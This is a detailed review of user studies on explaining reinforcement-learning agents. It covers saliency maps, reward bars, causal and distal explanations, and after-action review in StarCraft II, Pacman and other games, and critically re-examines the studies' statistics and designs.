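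This calculation ignores the unequal displays, however: the Everything group could read four rows of five saliency maps, and the Saliency group only one. In their 2020 report, Anderson and colleagues therefore give four estimates for each decision, according to how many rows a person might have read. With the invented times above, each additional row adds 0.8 minutes:

| Rows of maps read | Expected time (minutes) |
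|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.4 |

If the group took 5.6 minutes, that time would exceed only the first estimate. The 2020 report claims only that the real times exceeded the estimate for one row. So the extra time might have come from fitting the maps and bars together, or people may have looked at a second row.

Multiplying by the number of rows probably overcorrects. The Saliency group's extra time includes writing an answer about the most important map, and the Everything group wrote only one such answer, however many rows it read. People may also get through later rows faster once they know the layout. The right estimate is therefore probably between the lowest and the highest. The researchers acknowledge that finding it would have required eye tracking, which they had decided against because of the cost of recording 124 people.

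### Time pressure

Anderson and colleagues made the same calculation for the time-pressure ratings. The Everything group felt more hurried than estimated (t(29) = 2.29, p = .015, d = 0.59), which they take to confirm that the burden was disproportionate.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value of .015 implies. That value matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test gives .029, which would still be significant. A more serious problem is that the test seems to ignore error in the estimate. The 29 degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers compared the 30 Everything ratings with a single fixed number, but that number combines the averages of three other groups, each of which would have been somewhat different with other participants.

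If ratings varied about equally within all four groups, the correct standard error is nearly twice as large:

- Error in the Everything average alone: σ × √(1/30) ≈ 0.18σ
- Error in the whole comparison: σ × √(1/30 + 1/31 + 1/32 + 1/31) ≈ 0.36σ

A t of 2.29 with the smaller error implies a gap of about 0.42σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Dividing that gap by the larger error gives a t of about 1.2 and a two-sided p-value of about .25. The published effect size of 0.59 implies a larger gap, but even that would give a p-value of about .10.

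The ratings are therefore compatible with each explanation adding some time pressure and the combination adding none beyond that. The estimate in this test also assumes one row of maps. If reading maps made people feel rushed, allowing for more rows would raise the estimate and shrink the gap.

The Everything participants still rated time pressure well above the Saliency and Rewards groups on average, and they ran out of time more often. One of them found it "confusing all around" to work out the main factor from the maps and bars. It remains doubtful, though, that the burden of using both explanations was greater than the sum of their separate burdens.

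### The reasons people gave

The written reasons show more directly what participants did with the explanations. After each prediction, the interface asked why they thought the agent would attack that object. Anderson and colleagues sorted the answers with six codes, using the same procedure as for the descriptions, and reached more than 80% agreement. This table shows how often the average participant gave each kind of reason over the 14 decisions:

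| Reason for the prediction | Control | Saliency | Rewards | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the current game, such as an object's health | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Something the agent had done before | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Something in an earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would show | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| The agent acts at random or for no good reason | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
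| What the participant would do | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The columns can add up to more or less than 14, because an answer could contain several of these reasons or none. The fifth code was rare, but one Saliency participant gave up on an agent they described as "rogue and insane".

Participants based most of their predictions on the map. The two codes for explanations add up to 4.3 of 14 predictions in the Everything group and 2.4 in the Saliency group. This alone could explain much of the weak effect on accuracy. Suppose that using an explanation raised a person's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. Someone who used an explanation for 4.3 predictions would then gain less than one correct answer over the whole session, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

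These figures are probably underestimates, because an explanation can influence a prediction without appearing in the participant's written reason. A participant who learned from the saliency maps that health matters might write only that a fort has low health.

### Predicting the explanation first

The fourth code, which surprised the researchers, covers predicting the agent's action by first imagining the explanation that would follow it. Many participants did this. One participant in the Rewards group chose an object because it would "provide the most damage rewards" and the most destruction rewards, in effect guessing which attack would have the tallest reward bars.

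People who had seen bars did this more than three times as often as people who had seen only maps (p < .001), with effect sizes of nearly one standard deviation. Some of that difference may come from vocabulary. Bars show points and rewards, so mentions of them are easy to spot, but the saliency maps cover health, size and side, which are also visible in the game. One Saliency participant, for example, wrote that the target was a small enemy fort with fairly low health. Anderson and colleagues coded this as a reference to the current game, but acknowledge that the participant may have been thinking of the maps.

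Imagining the bars is appealing because the agent chooses the attack with the highest total. But the participant has to guess the totals, and the map gives little idea of the future reward the agent expects.

The researchers say it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict overall. They could have examined this more closely by comparing each person's accuracy with and without an imagined explanation, but they don't report that comparison.

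In the Everything group, 91% of the imagined explanations were about bars alone. The group's 30 participants averaged 3.3 imagined explanations each, or about 99 in total, so only about nine involved maps, even though the group made 420 predictions. Only two participants imagined both kinds together. One was the person who had found the display confusing all around. The other, who got decision 10 right, described the agent checking whether an object is a friend or an enemy and then destroying the one with the highest value.

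The vocabulary problem applies here too, so the true number of combinations may be higher. It is still striking that people with up to 20 maps at each decision wrote almost entirely about the bars when they imagined what would come next.

### Did the bars draw attention away from the map?

The Rewards group referred to the current game in 65% of its predictions, compared with 74% for Everything, 80% for Saliency and 83% for Control. The four groups differed significantly (F(3, 120) = 6.05, p = .0007). Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference among the other three groups and concluded that the Rewards group had relied on the game significantly less than each of them.

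That is clear for Control and Saliency, but it doesn't follow for Everything, because the test that left out the Rewards group couldn't compare Rewards with Everything. The published averages and variance give a p-value of about .04 for the difference between those two groups, or about .25 after correcting for the six possible pairs of groups.

The counts for single decisions are identical for Control and Saliency from decision 2 to decision 11, which looks like a copying error. The Saliency counts also average 11.5, not the published 11.2. The published averages fit the statistical test, so the mistake is probably confined to the Saliency counts.

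The researchers suggest that Rewards participants may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars, which were in a different part of the screen from the game. With four attacks to show, there was no good way to put the bars next to the objects they described. Participants could have learned to think about the bars and overlook the map as a result.

The pattern of errors doesn't support this as the reason for Everything's poor results. Everything was the least accurate group at decisions 6, 9 and 11, but Rewards mentioned the game least at those decisions. Decision 10 doesn't fit either. All 32 Rewards participants got it wrong, although 25 of them referred to the current game, matching their highest count of the session. They may have been using the wrong part of the map, since the one published comment from the group is about the forts' health, not the tank's.

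### Which causes the records can separate

The best-supported reason is that participants in the Everything group failed to combine the two explanations. If they thought mostly in terms of the reward bars, the saliency maps would have added little, and they should have predicted about as well as the Rewards group. Over the whole session, they roughly did. This doesn't explain why they did worse than every other group at decisions 6, 9 and 11, but those three results could easily be chance.

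Overload could explain a real disadvantage, but the Everything group's extra time doesn't match its pattern of errors. The group took longer than its lowest estimate at every decision, including 10 and 12, where it was the most accurate. Participants filled in the workload questionnaire only once, so it can't show how workload varied between decisions. Overload would also have to have left the written descriptions unaffected, which is possible if people picked up the gist over 14 decisions but had no time to absorb the details.

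The time limit can't have had much direct effect, because the Everything group finished about 96% of its decisions in time. It could still have made people hurry through the explanations. An experiment without a time limit would separate the effects of hurrying from those of confusion.

These causes may be connected. People may have failed to combine the maps and bars because they were overloaded, or because the bars seemed sufficient and they never looked at the maps. Participants' written reasons would be the same in both cases. Eye tracking would show whether they looked at the maps, and at how many rows, but not whether they understood them. Separating the effect of the combination from the effect of 15 more maps would have required another group, with either four rows of maps and no bars or one row of maps and the bars.

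After a further study, Dodge and colleagues suggested another possible reason, which was that participants were spending energy on inventing a procedure for studying the agent as well as on understanding it. This idea led to their work on after-action review.

People can benefit from seeing two explanations of an agent at once. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), participants had to identify an agent's preferences from reward decomposition, from a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, or from both. In one condition, neither explanation alone always led to better results than random guessing, but the two together did. Identifying preferences is closer to describing an agent than to predicting its next move, so this result agrees with the tank experiment more than it contradicts it.

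### Explanations on demand

Anderson and colleagues proposed showing explanations on demand, because different people find different decisions easy. An explanation seemed unnecessary, and might even get in the way, at the four decisions where at least three-quarters of the Control group were right. In 2020 they further proposed that users choose both the kind and the amount of explanation they see.

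This would reduce clutter, but it relies on people knowing when they need help. The Rewards participant who chose the weakest fort at decision 10 showed no sign of doubt, so they would have had little reason to ask for help. It also might not get people to combine explanations. People in the Everything group could already ignore the maps, and their written reasons suggest that they mostly did.

Later tests in other settings have had mixed results. In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025), 96 people analysed data with a language model's help. Explanations that people called up themselves caused less extraneous load than automatic ones, and lower load was associated with more trust and better performance. Because the experiment varied how explanations appeared and not the load itself, the evidence that lower load improves performance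 is weaker than the evidence that calling up explanations reduces load.

In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) compared the same two arrangements with 40 people and found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference, and neither trust nor satisfaction measures how well people understood the robot.

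Giving people control can also add work. *SelfIE* (2024) let 21 people move freely through a set of assembly instructions. They rated their workload at 66 on average, compared with 51 for conventional instructions (p = .014), partly because they kept considering which part to assemble next. Yet 13 of the 21 saw the extra effort as positive, and one said it was worthwhile for a better understanding of the model. Some of the added load was apparently what cognitive load theory calls germane.

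Oregon State's later StarCraft interface lets users open an explanation at any decision point. Dodge and colleagues didn't compare it with one that shows explanations all the time, so their proposal is still untested for the task that prompted it, predicting what an agent will do next.

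## Other experiments: do explanations improve prediction in StarCraft and other games?

In the tank experiment, people who saw saliency maps, reward bars or both weren't reliably better at predicting what the agent would do than people who saw neither. Other researchers have improved people's predictions with a different kind of explanation, a short sentence that answers "why?". The clearest case is a StarCraft II experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019).

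### How a causal model answers "why?"

Their agent played a cut-down version of the game with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines, and attack. Supply depots let a player support more units, and barracks produce marines.

To explain the agent's choices, the researchers made an action influence model, a diagram whose arrows show how quantities in the game affect one another. Each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of friendly units, but only when the agent trains marines. The researchers drew the arrows by hand. While the agent was training, a program used its experience to estimate the strength of each effect.

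Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot. The program starts with the quantity that this action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards:

more supply depots → more friendly units → more enemy units and buildings destroyed

If the chain is long, the program keeps only the first and last links, to avoid overwhelming the reader.

People can also ask why the agent didn't do something else. In the researchers' example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another depot. To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program works out that the agent would need three depots for barracks to be the better choice. It then answers that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer doesn't mention that the agent has one depot and would need three.

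In Lim and Dey's classification, these are Why and Why Not explanations. They reflect the agent's workings less directly than reward bars do, because the agent doesn't use the action influence model. Madumal and colleagues therefore checked how well the model could predict the agent's actions, and the simplest version predicted them correctly 94.7% of the time.

### Better predictions, but no more trust

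The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips of a game. In the groups with explanations, they also asked "why" or "why not" about any action. Finally, all participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

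| Group | Average score (of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |
| Relevant variables: which quantity an action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| Detailed causal explanation, with smaller steps added | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |

The percentages come from a second analysis, in which "I don't know" scored zero. This lowered the averages by at most 0.1 points, so hardly anyone had given that answer.

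The causal group scored 2.4 points more than the group without explanations (p = .006), or 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of a prediction to just over two. The causal group also scored higher than the relevant-variables group (p = .034). Both groups' explanations included text and a diagram, so connecting the action to a goal seems to have mattered.

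Participants given the detailed causal explanations did slightly worse than those given the simpler ones, but the difference wasn't significant, so this result doesn't show that the extra detail helped or did harm. The advantage of the detailed explanations over no explanation wasn't significant either (p = .097).

The width of the confidence interval implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The causal group's lead was therefore nearly 0.9 standard deviations, larger than the Everything group's lead in descriptions in the tank experiment. The tank experiment had groups of about the same size, so it would probably have detected an equally large gain in prediction. Sample size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, although the true gain in StarCraft could be much smaller than the measured average.

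Madumal and colleagues excluded people who spent only a few seconds on the explanations and questions, or who gave careless reasons for their predictions. They don't report how many people they excluded from each group. If they excluded more careless people from the groups that had explanations to read, those groups would have had an advantage that didn't come from the explanations.

Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. They rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variables ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. But although the causal group predicted the agent better, they rated their own understanding of it only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the other two groups did, and the difference was not significant.

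The explanations had no significant effect on trust either. The researchers asked participants whether they had confidence in the agent and whether it seemed predictable, reliable and safe. They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. In the second case, more trust would not have been a good result, because people who understand a poor agent should trust it less.

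### Choosing an action or choosing a target

The better predictions have more to do with what people had to choose between than with the multiple-choice format. Participants in the tank game could click on any object on the map, but there were usually only four objects, so their task was a kind of multiple choice too.

Every action in the tank game is an attack, and the hardest decisions were between similar targets, such as three big forts. In StarCraft, the options were different kinds of action. Causal explanations teach facts such as that marines come from barracks and that an attack needs marines, and someone who knows these facts can rule out some of the options without any numbers.

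Participants may therefore have learned how the game works rather than how the agent decides. The action influence model describes the effects of actions in the game, and participants rated their own StarCraft experience at only 2.0 out of 5. However, Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between experience and score (p = .45), although experienced players should have predicted better if only knowledge of the game mattered. They suggest that their version of the game may have differed too much from the normal one for experience to help.

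The predictions are also hard to judge, because the researchers don't make clear whether "I don't know" was one of the three answers they offered. If it was, guessing between the two remaining actions would be right half the time, and the group without explanations, at 53%, had learned almost nothing from watching. If all three answers were actions, guessing would be right a third of the time, and that group had learned a fair amount.

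### Explanations that name the next move

In the same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants definitely had three actions to choose from, plus "I don't know". In a similar StarCraft battle, people without explanations were right 38% of the time and people with causal explanations 53%. Both figures are 15 percentage points lower than in 2019. One possible reason is that the first study offered only two actions, which would mean that people without explanations were close to guessing in both studies. The clips may also have been harder in the follow-up.

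The follow-up tested a new kind of explanation, called a distal explanation, which mentions a future action that depends on the current one. The team had asked 30 people to explain agents' behaviour in their own words, and noticed that they often mentioned such actions. One such explanation is that the agent trains a marine because the number of friendly units is below the best number, 18, and that this makes it possible to attack and destroy enemy units and buildings.

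Ninety people took part. Each saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle: destroy the enemy's base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue: find a missing unit and bring it back | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint building: help the agent make an elite unit | 46% | 50% | 81% |

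Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios. The evidence for ordinary causal explanations is weaker. Their advantage in the battle was significant (p = .019) only in a test that treated all 120 answers in each group as independent, although each person had given four of them. When the team compared people's scores, the p-value was .056. In the other two scenarios, causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation in either test. The 15-point gap in the battle matches the one in the 2019 study, which makes it more believable, but causal explanations apparently don't help equally in every scenario.

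The most impressive figure, 81% in joint building, comes from a scenario in which participants controlled part of the map and were asked what they would do next to help the agent. This is useful to measure, since people may well have to work alongside agents, but it doesn't test prediction, because a person can choose a helpful action without being able to say what the agent will do.

In the other two scenarios, the explanations were unusually similar to the test. A distal explanation names an action that the current one makes possible, and the test asked participants what the agent would do next. They couldn't simply copy the answer, because the test used new clips, but someone who has read several times that training marines leads to an attack has had practice at what the test measures. Designers who want people to predict an agent should probably use explanations like these, but success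 on this test doesn't show that people understood the agent's reasons better in general.

### Agent teams and opinions of clarity

Other StarCraft studies have looked at teams of agents. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, condensed such games into short lists of what the team did. In one scenario, four tanks fought four enemies, and in a harder one, the tanks also had to pass through eight points on the map.

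Participants watched five games from each scenario, with and without explanations, and rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. The researchers report 86.67% agreement that the explanations were good in the simple scenario and 83.33% in the harder one. They don't say how many people took part, and they didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agents.

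*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, used the same approach with 31 participants and ten games from a related set of StarCraft II scenarios. An explanation for the simpler scenario lists what the four tanks did in each interval. They first move away from the enemy, then spread out, and later all fire at enemy 1, followed by enemies 4, 2 and 3. Median ratings were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 in both scenarios.

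These ratings are again only opinions. Participants rated six statements, one of which was that the explanation contained accurate information. They could compare the list with the video, but they had no way to check whether it captured what the agents had learned.

The researchers did check this in another way, by making the tanks follow the list as a fixed plan. The tanks won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% for the original agents. When the researchers removed the step in which the tanks spread out, the win rate fell to 19.8%. This is good evidence that the list contains the moves that mattered, at least in a scenario with little randomness, where the same plan can work repeatedly. But this check did not test the viewers. The researchers could easily have shown them the start of a new game and asked which enemy the tanks would attack next.

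The lists also mostly answer What questions. They give the order in which the tanks attack the enemies but not the reason for it. A viewer could find such a list clear and use it to predict the next target without knowing why enemy 4 comes before enemy 2.

### Saliency maps with summaries of behaviour

The tank experiment combined two explanations of single decisions. Other researchers have instead combined an explanation of single decisions with a summary of how the agent behaves overall.

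In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used three agents that played Pacman. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some saw clips picked at random from the agent's games, while others saw clips a program had picked to show varied moments when the agent's choice mattered most, measured by how much its Q-values differed between actions. Half of each set also saw saliency maps over the clips, which made four groups of 33 or 34 people, 133 in all.

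Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that were important to it. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose one from each pair to play on their behalf. This choice tests trust as well as understanding. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes trust that people show by relying on an agent from trust that they report on a scale, as participants did in Madumal and colleagues' study.

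People who saw the well-chosen clips were significantly better at selecting the important objects than people who saw random clips. Among people without saliency maps, they were also better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the tasks. The group with both well-chosen clips and maps scored highest for its written descriptions, but this was only a tendency. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps also tended to choose the stronger agent more often.

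As in the tank experiment, people mostly ignored the saliency maps. Most of Huber and colleagues' participants didn't mention them when justifying their answers, and one doubted that the green highlighting was "useful or relevant". The maps moved with the video, which made them harder to follow than the still maps of the tank game. They did seem to help people notice that the agent relied on Pacman's own position, which players tend to take for granted. The scoring in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a later study with Pacman agents, could hide such an effect, because participants received the point for Pacman whether or not they had selected it.

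The results also suggest one possible reason why the other groups in the tank experiment found it hard to beat the Control group. Huber and colleagues point out that researchers who test explanations of single decisions also choose which decisions to show, and that this choice may itself have a large effect on understanding. All four groups in the tank experiment saw the same varied decisions, so Control had a fairly good summary of the agent's behaviour even without explanations.

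### Reward bars with summaries of behaviour

Some of the same researchers then replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested 127 people with agents that drove on a highway and 159 with agents that played Pacman. Each of the four groups again saw either ordinary or well-chosen moments, with or without the bars. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, or whether it had no preference.

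People with bars did significantly better than people without them in both the highway game (p-values between .014 and .018) and Pacman (p < .001). Well-chosen moments helped only in Pacman, and only compared with ordinary moments without bars (p = .002). Across all the agents, people who had both bars and well-chosen moments did no better than people who had bars with ordinary moments.

Septon and colleagues argue that the combination did help when an agent's preferences were close. They give two examples, a driver that valued speed at 8 points and changing lanes at 5, and a Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. These are the shares of correct answers:

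| What participants saw | Driver | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 18% | 12% |
| Well-chosen moments | 26% | 30% |
| Ordinary moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Well-chosen moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

For the driver, the group with both explanations did best, but the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap (41–69% and 34–54%), so the well-chosen moments may have added nothing. For the Pacman agent, the bars added almost nothing to the well-chosen moments. No group beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three possible answers for this agent, so its results are weak evidence that explanations help.

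The study's design also limits what we can conclude from the bars' success. People with bars saw still pictures and people without them saw videos, so the groups differed in more than the explanation. The task also suited the bars very well, because participants had to say which type of reward the agent preferred. For the Pacman agents, the researchers had worked out the correct answers partly from the Q-values. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

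The same could be said of the description score in the tank experiment, where much of the bars' benefit came from the idea that the agent maximises its score. In both cases, people learned what the display showed them. This is useful because users often need to know an agent's priorities. But nobody in the Pacman or highway studies had to predict an agent's next move, so the results can't show whether knowing its priorities helps people make such predictions.

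Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to how well they did. In the highway task, the four groups were about equally confident and satisfied, although those who saw bars gave more correct answers. In Pacman, people who saw bars did much better than people who saw only well-chosen videos, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

### What might explain the different results

Saliency maps have the weakest record. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* found no overall benefit for prediction in Pacman, although participants could match the maps with the right clips, so they could make some sense of them. Huber and colleagues mention two studies in which saliency maps did help people predict how a program would classify photographs, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. Photographs are an easier case because a highlighted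 dog's head probably means the answer is "dog", whereas a highlighted ghost in Pacman could mean that the agent is about to chase it or run away.

Most experiments on saliency maps for RL agents have used Atari games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Maps might be more useful in a strategy game, where there is more to overlook than in a simple arcade game, but the tank experiment provides little evidence of this.

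Explanations helped most when they contained the information people needed to answer the question. Reward bars helped people name an agent's priorities, and distal explanations helped them name its next action. Even saliency maps worked well when Greydanus and colleagues asked which part of the screen an agent was using. This would also explain much of what happened in the tank experiment, where the bars gave people the information they needed to describe the agent but not the estimates they needed to predict its choice on a new map.

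For the same reason, a second explanation may add little if the first already answers the question, as the reward bars did in Septon and colleagues' study. The strongest evidence for combining explanations is still the 2023 study of counterfactual outcomes described earlier, where each explanation apparently gave information that the other lacked.

Summaries of an agent's behaviour can also help people predict its actions, if they suit the way people learn from examples. Huber and colleagues cite studies by Huang and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, who chose examples from which a simulated learner could infer the rest of the agent's behaviour. People predicted the agent's actions better when the simulated learner learned as they did. But they seemed to learn differently in different settings, so a summary that works for one game may fail in another.

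The agents also differed in how predictable they were. A simple model using nine quantities could predict almost 95% of the StarCraft agent's actions. The tank agent's behavior was harder to summarize, as decisions 6 and 10 showed. People can't learn a rule from an explanation unless the agent follows one simple enough to remember.

Researchers could measure how useful an explanation is for predicting an agent's choices before recruiting anyone. They could write a simple program based on what a participant might reasonably learn from the explanation, then count how many of the agent's choices it predicts correctly. If the program predicts poorly, people probably will too, even if they find the explanation clear.

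The StarCraft and tank experiments used different agents, explanations and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. A direct test would give people either causal sentences or reward bars for the same agent, then ask them both what kind of action the agent will take next and which target it will choose. If the causal sentences helped people predict only the kind of action, the difference in questions would explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. If they helped with both predictions, participants in the tank experiment may have had the wrong kind of explanation.

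## After-action review for AI: the procedure and the think-aloud studies

In the tank experiment, no explanation worked best for everyone or at every decision. In their retrospective on the Oregon State studies, Dodge and colleagues write that they first suspected the agent was the cause. It calculated a value for each attack without predicting what the map would look like afterwards, and people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its world. The group therefore built a second agent that predicts what will happen next, so that an explanation could show its predictions.

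They also suspected that participants were using up energy deciding what to look at, what to compare it with and what to write down, so they supplied a routine adapted from the US Army's reviews of its training exercises.

The retrospective presents this second idea as a lesson from a 22-person study of the new agent's explanations, but Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, had already tried the routine on 11 people, and the 22 people used it as well. The 2020 paper also gives a different motive: to keep people from reaching different verdicts on the same agent just because they used different methods. Neither study measured whether participants' verdicts agreed.

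Participants in the tank experiment predicted and described an agent, while the later studies asked people to judge when they would let the agent play on their behalf. That judgment requires some idea of where the agent goes wrong, but not the ability to predict every move.

### From a team of soldiers to one assessor

The US Army devised after-action review (AAR) in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader gathers information about the exercise beforehand and opens the session by restating its aims. The leader asks open questions about what happened, encourages different points of view, and gets the group to agree on one account. The group then discusses what went wrong and how to avoid it, and finishes with a plan for future training.

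Hospitals, transport services and fire crews have since adopted the method. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur that found a moderate benefit overall. But in an ordinary review, people learn by discussing their own performance. An AI agent learns nothing from the discussion, so these findings are only indirect evidence that a review helps people assess an agent.

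The Oregon State version, AAR/AI, follows a medical adaptation by Taylor Sawyer and Shad Deering. The initials of their seven steps spell DEBRIEF: define the rules, explain the objectives, benchmark the performance, review the plan, identify the actual events, examine their causes and formalize the lessons. AAR/AI has no benchmark step and splits the last step in two:

| Step | What the assessor hears or answers |
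|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | A tutorial on the game and the evaluation |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | A tutorial on what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. Review the plan | What should happen in the next three rounds? |
| 4. Identify the actual events | What took place in those rounds? |
| 5. Examine why | Why did the rounds go as they did? Then, with the explanation: why did the AI do what it did? |
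| 6. Formalize learning from this decision | Would you let the AI make these decisions for you? What would you change? |
| 7. Formalize learning from the whole session | A final questionnaire |

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, for each decision under review. Before seeing the explanation in step 5, the assessor also notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. The researchers took these three categories from a commentator's analysis of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent.

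An Army review spreads knowledge through a team, while AAR/AI helps one person learn about an agent and judge it. A facilitator still asks the questions, but an assessor who misremembers a fight has no teammates to correct them. Soldiers can explain their own actions, whereas an assessor has to rely on a display that explains the agent's choice. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) later applied after-action review to human-AI teams, with a tool that lets people question an AI teammate's decisions through a chatbot.

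AAR/AI also differs in that assessors compare what happened with what they themselves expected, whereas soldiers compare it with what their commander intended. The "should" in step 3's question could ask for a prediction or a recommendation. If an assessor writes that the agent should buy marines and it buys something else, the assessor may have misunderstood the agent, or the agent may have chosen badly. Later steps can help to determine which, but only if the assessor considers both possibilities.

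### The Tug-of-War game

For these studies, the group built a game called Tug-of-War inside StarCraft II. Two AI players, Friendly and Enemy, fight in two lanes, top and bottom. Each player has a base called a Nexus in each lane and wins by destroying either of the opponent's Nexuses. If all four are still standing after 40 rounds, the player whose Nexus has the lowest health loses.

A round lasts 30 seconds. At each decision point, both players secretly buy buildings, and each may build in only one lane at a time. Every building then produces one soldier per round for the rest of the game:

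| Troops | Cost of a building (minerals) | Effective against |
|---|---|---|
| Marines | 50 | Immortals |
| Banelings | 75 | Marines |
| Immortals | 200 | Banelings |

Players receive 100 minerals a round, plus 75 for each pylon they have bought, up to three pylons. They can't control their troops, which march towards the enemy Nexus and fight whatever they meet, so all the strategy is in what they buy. Excluding pylons, a player with 100 minerals has seven options, including buying nothing, and a player with 1,000 has 715.

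The game is easier to review than full StarCraft because the agent makes one decision every 30 seconds and everyone can see when it does. But it is harder to review than the tank game, where the agent usually had only four targets.

### An agent that looks ahead

The Friendly agent uses three neural networks to choose a purchase:

1. The first network quickly ranks the possible purchases, and the agent keeps only the most promising.
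2. For each of these and each likely enemy purchase, the second network predicts the state of the game at the next decision point.
3. The agent repeats both steps from the predicted states, so that it looks two rounds ahead.
4. The third network estimates the chance of winning from each of the final states.
5. The agent passes these estimates back to the present with a rule called minimax.

Minimax assumes that the enemy will always make the purchase that is worst for the agent. Here is one round of it, with invented chances of winning:

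| Agent's purchase | If the enemy buys marines | If the enemy buys banelings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four marines | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Two banelings | 65% | 55% | 55% |

The agent buys banelings, although marines offer the best single outcome. With two rounds, each percentage in the middle columns would come from a similar table for the following round. Minimax treats the enemy as if it could see the agent's purchase before replying. The enemy can't do this in Tug-of-War, so the rule is somewhat cautious.

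AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, searches ahead in much the same way, but it can compute exactly what position will follow a move. The Tug-of-War agent has to predict how a battle will turn out, and its predictions can be wrong. According to XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, an entry in an online collection of explainable-AI tools, the agent trained by playing another AI until it usually won, then playing a copy of itself until it usually won again, and so on.

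Researchers call an agent like this model-based, because it has a model of what its actions will lead to. The tank agent was model-free. An explanation of either kind of agent can attach a number to each action, or several if the researchers split up the reward. If the agent is model-based, the explanation can also show the predicted future that the number came from. The Oregon State explanation shows these futures as a tree, with the present at the top and the possible purchases, enemy replies and predicted states branching below it.

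People can check the tree's predictions by watching the game. If the tree shows the enemy buying two marines in the next round, they only have to watch that round to see whether it happens. Participants in the tank experiment could not check a reward bar this way, because it covered all the reward the agent expected until its tank died.

### One decision through the loop

*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) uses one decision to show how the questions fit together. The researchers invented the user, Jane, but based the scenario on what they had found in their trained agent. At decision 11, the enemy bought buildings for nine marines in the bottom lane, whereas the agent had predicted a single immortal. Jane wants to know how the agent will respond at decision 12.

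**What should happen?** The enemy's bottom Nexus is the only one with low health, and the enemy now has nine more marines in that lane. Jane writes that she expects the agent to buy something for the bottom lane.

**What happened?** She watches the replay, and the agent buys for the top lane.

**Why?** Jane notes that this leaves the bottom lane exposed. She guesses that the agent is racing to win in the top lane before it loses in the bottom one. Then she opens the explanation, where most of the purchases have an estimated 98% or 99% chance of winning, whichever lane they are in. She decides that the agent knew about the threat but underestimated how urgent it was.

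**What would you change?** She suggests training the agent more on situations where it has large forces in one lane and the enemy has a small advantage in the other.

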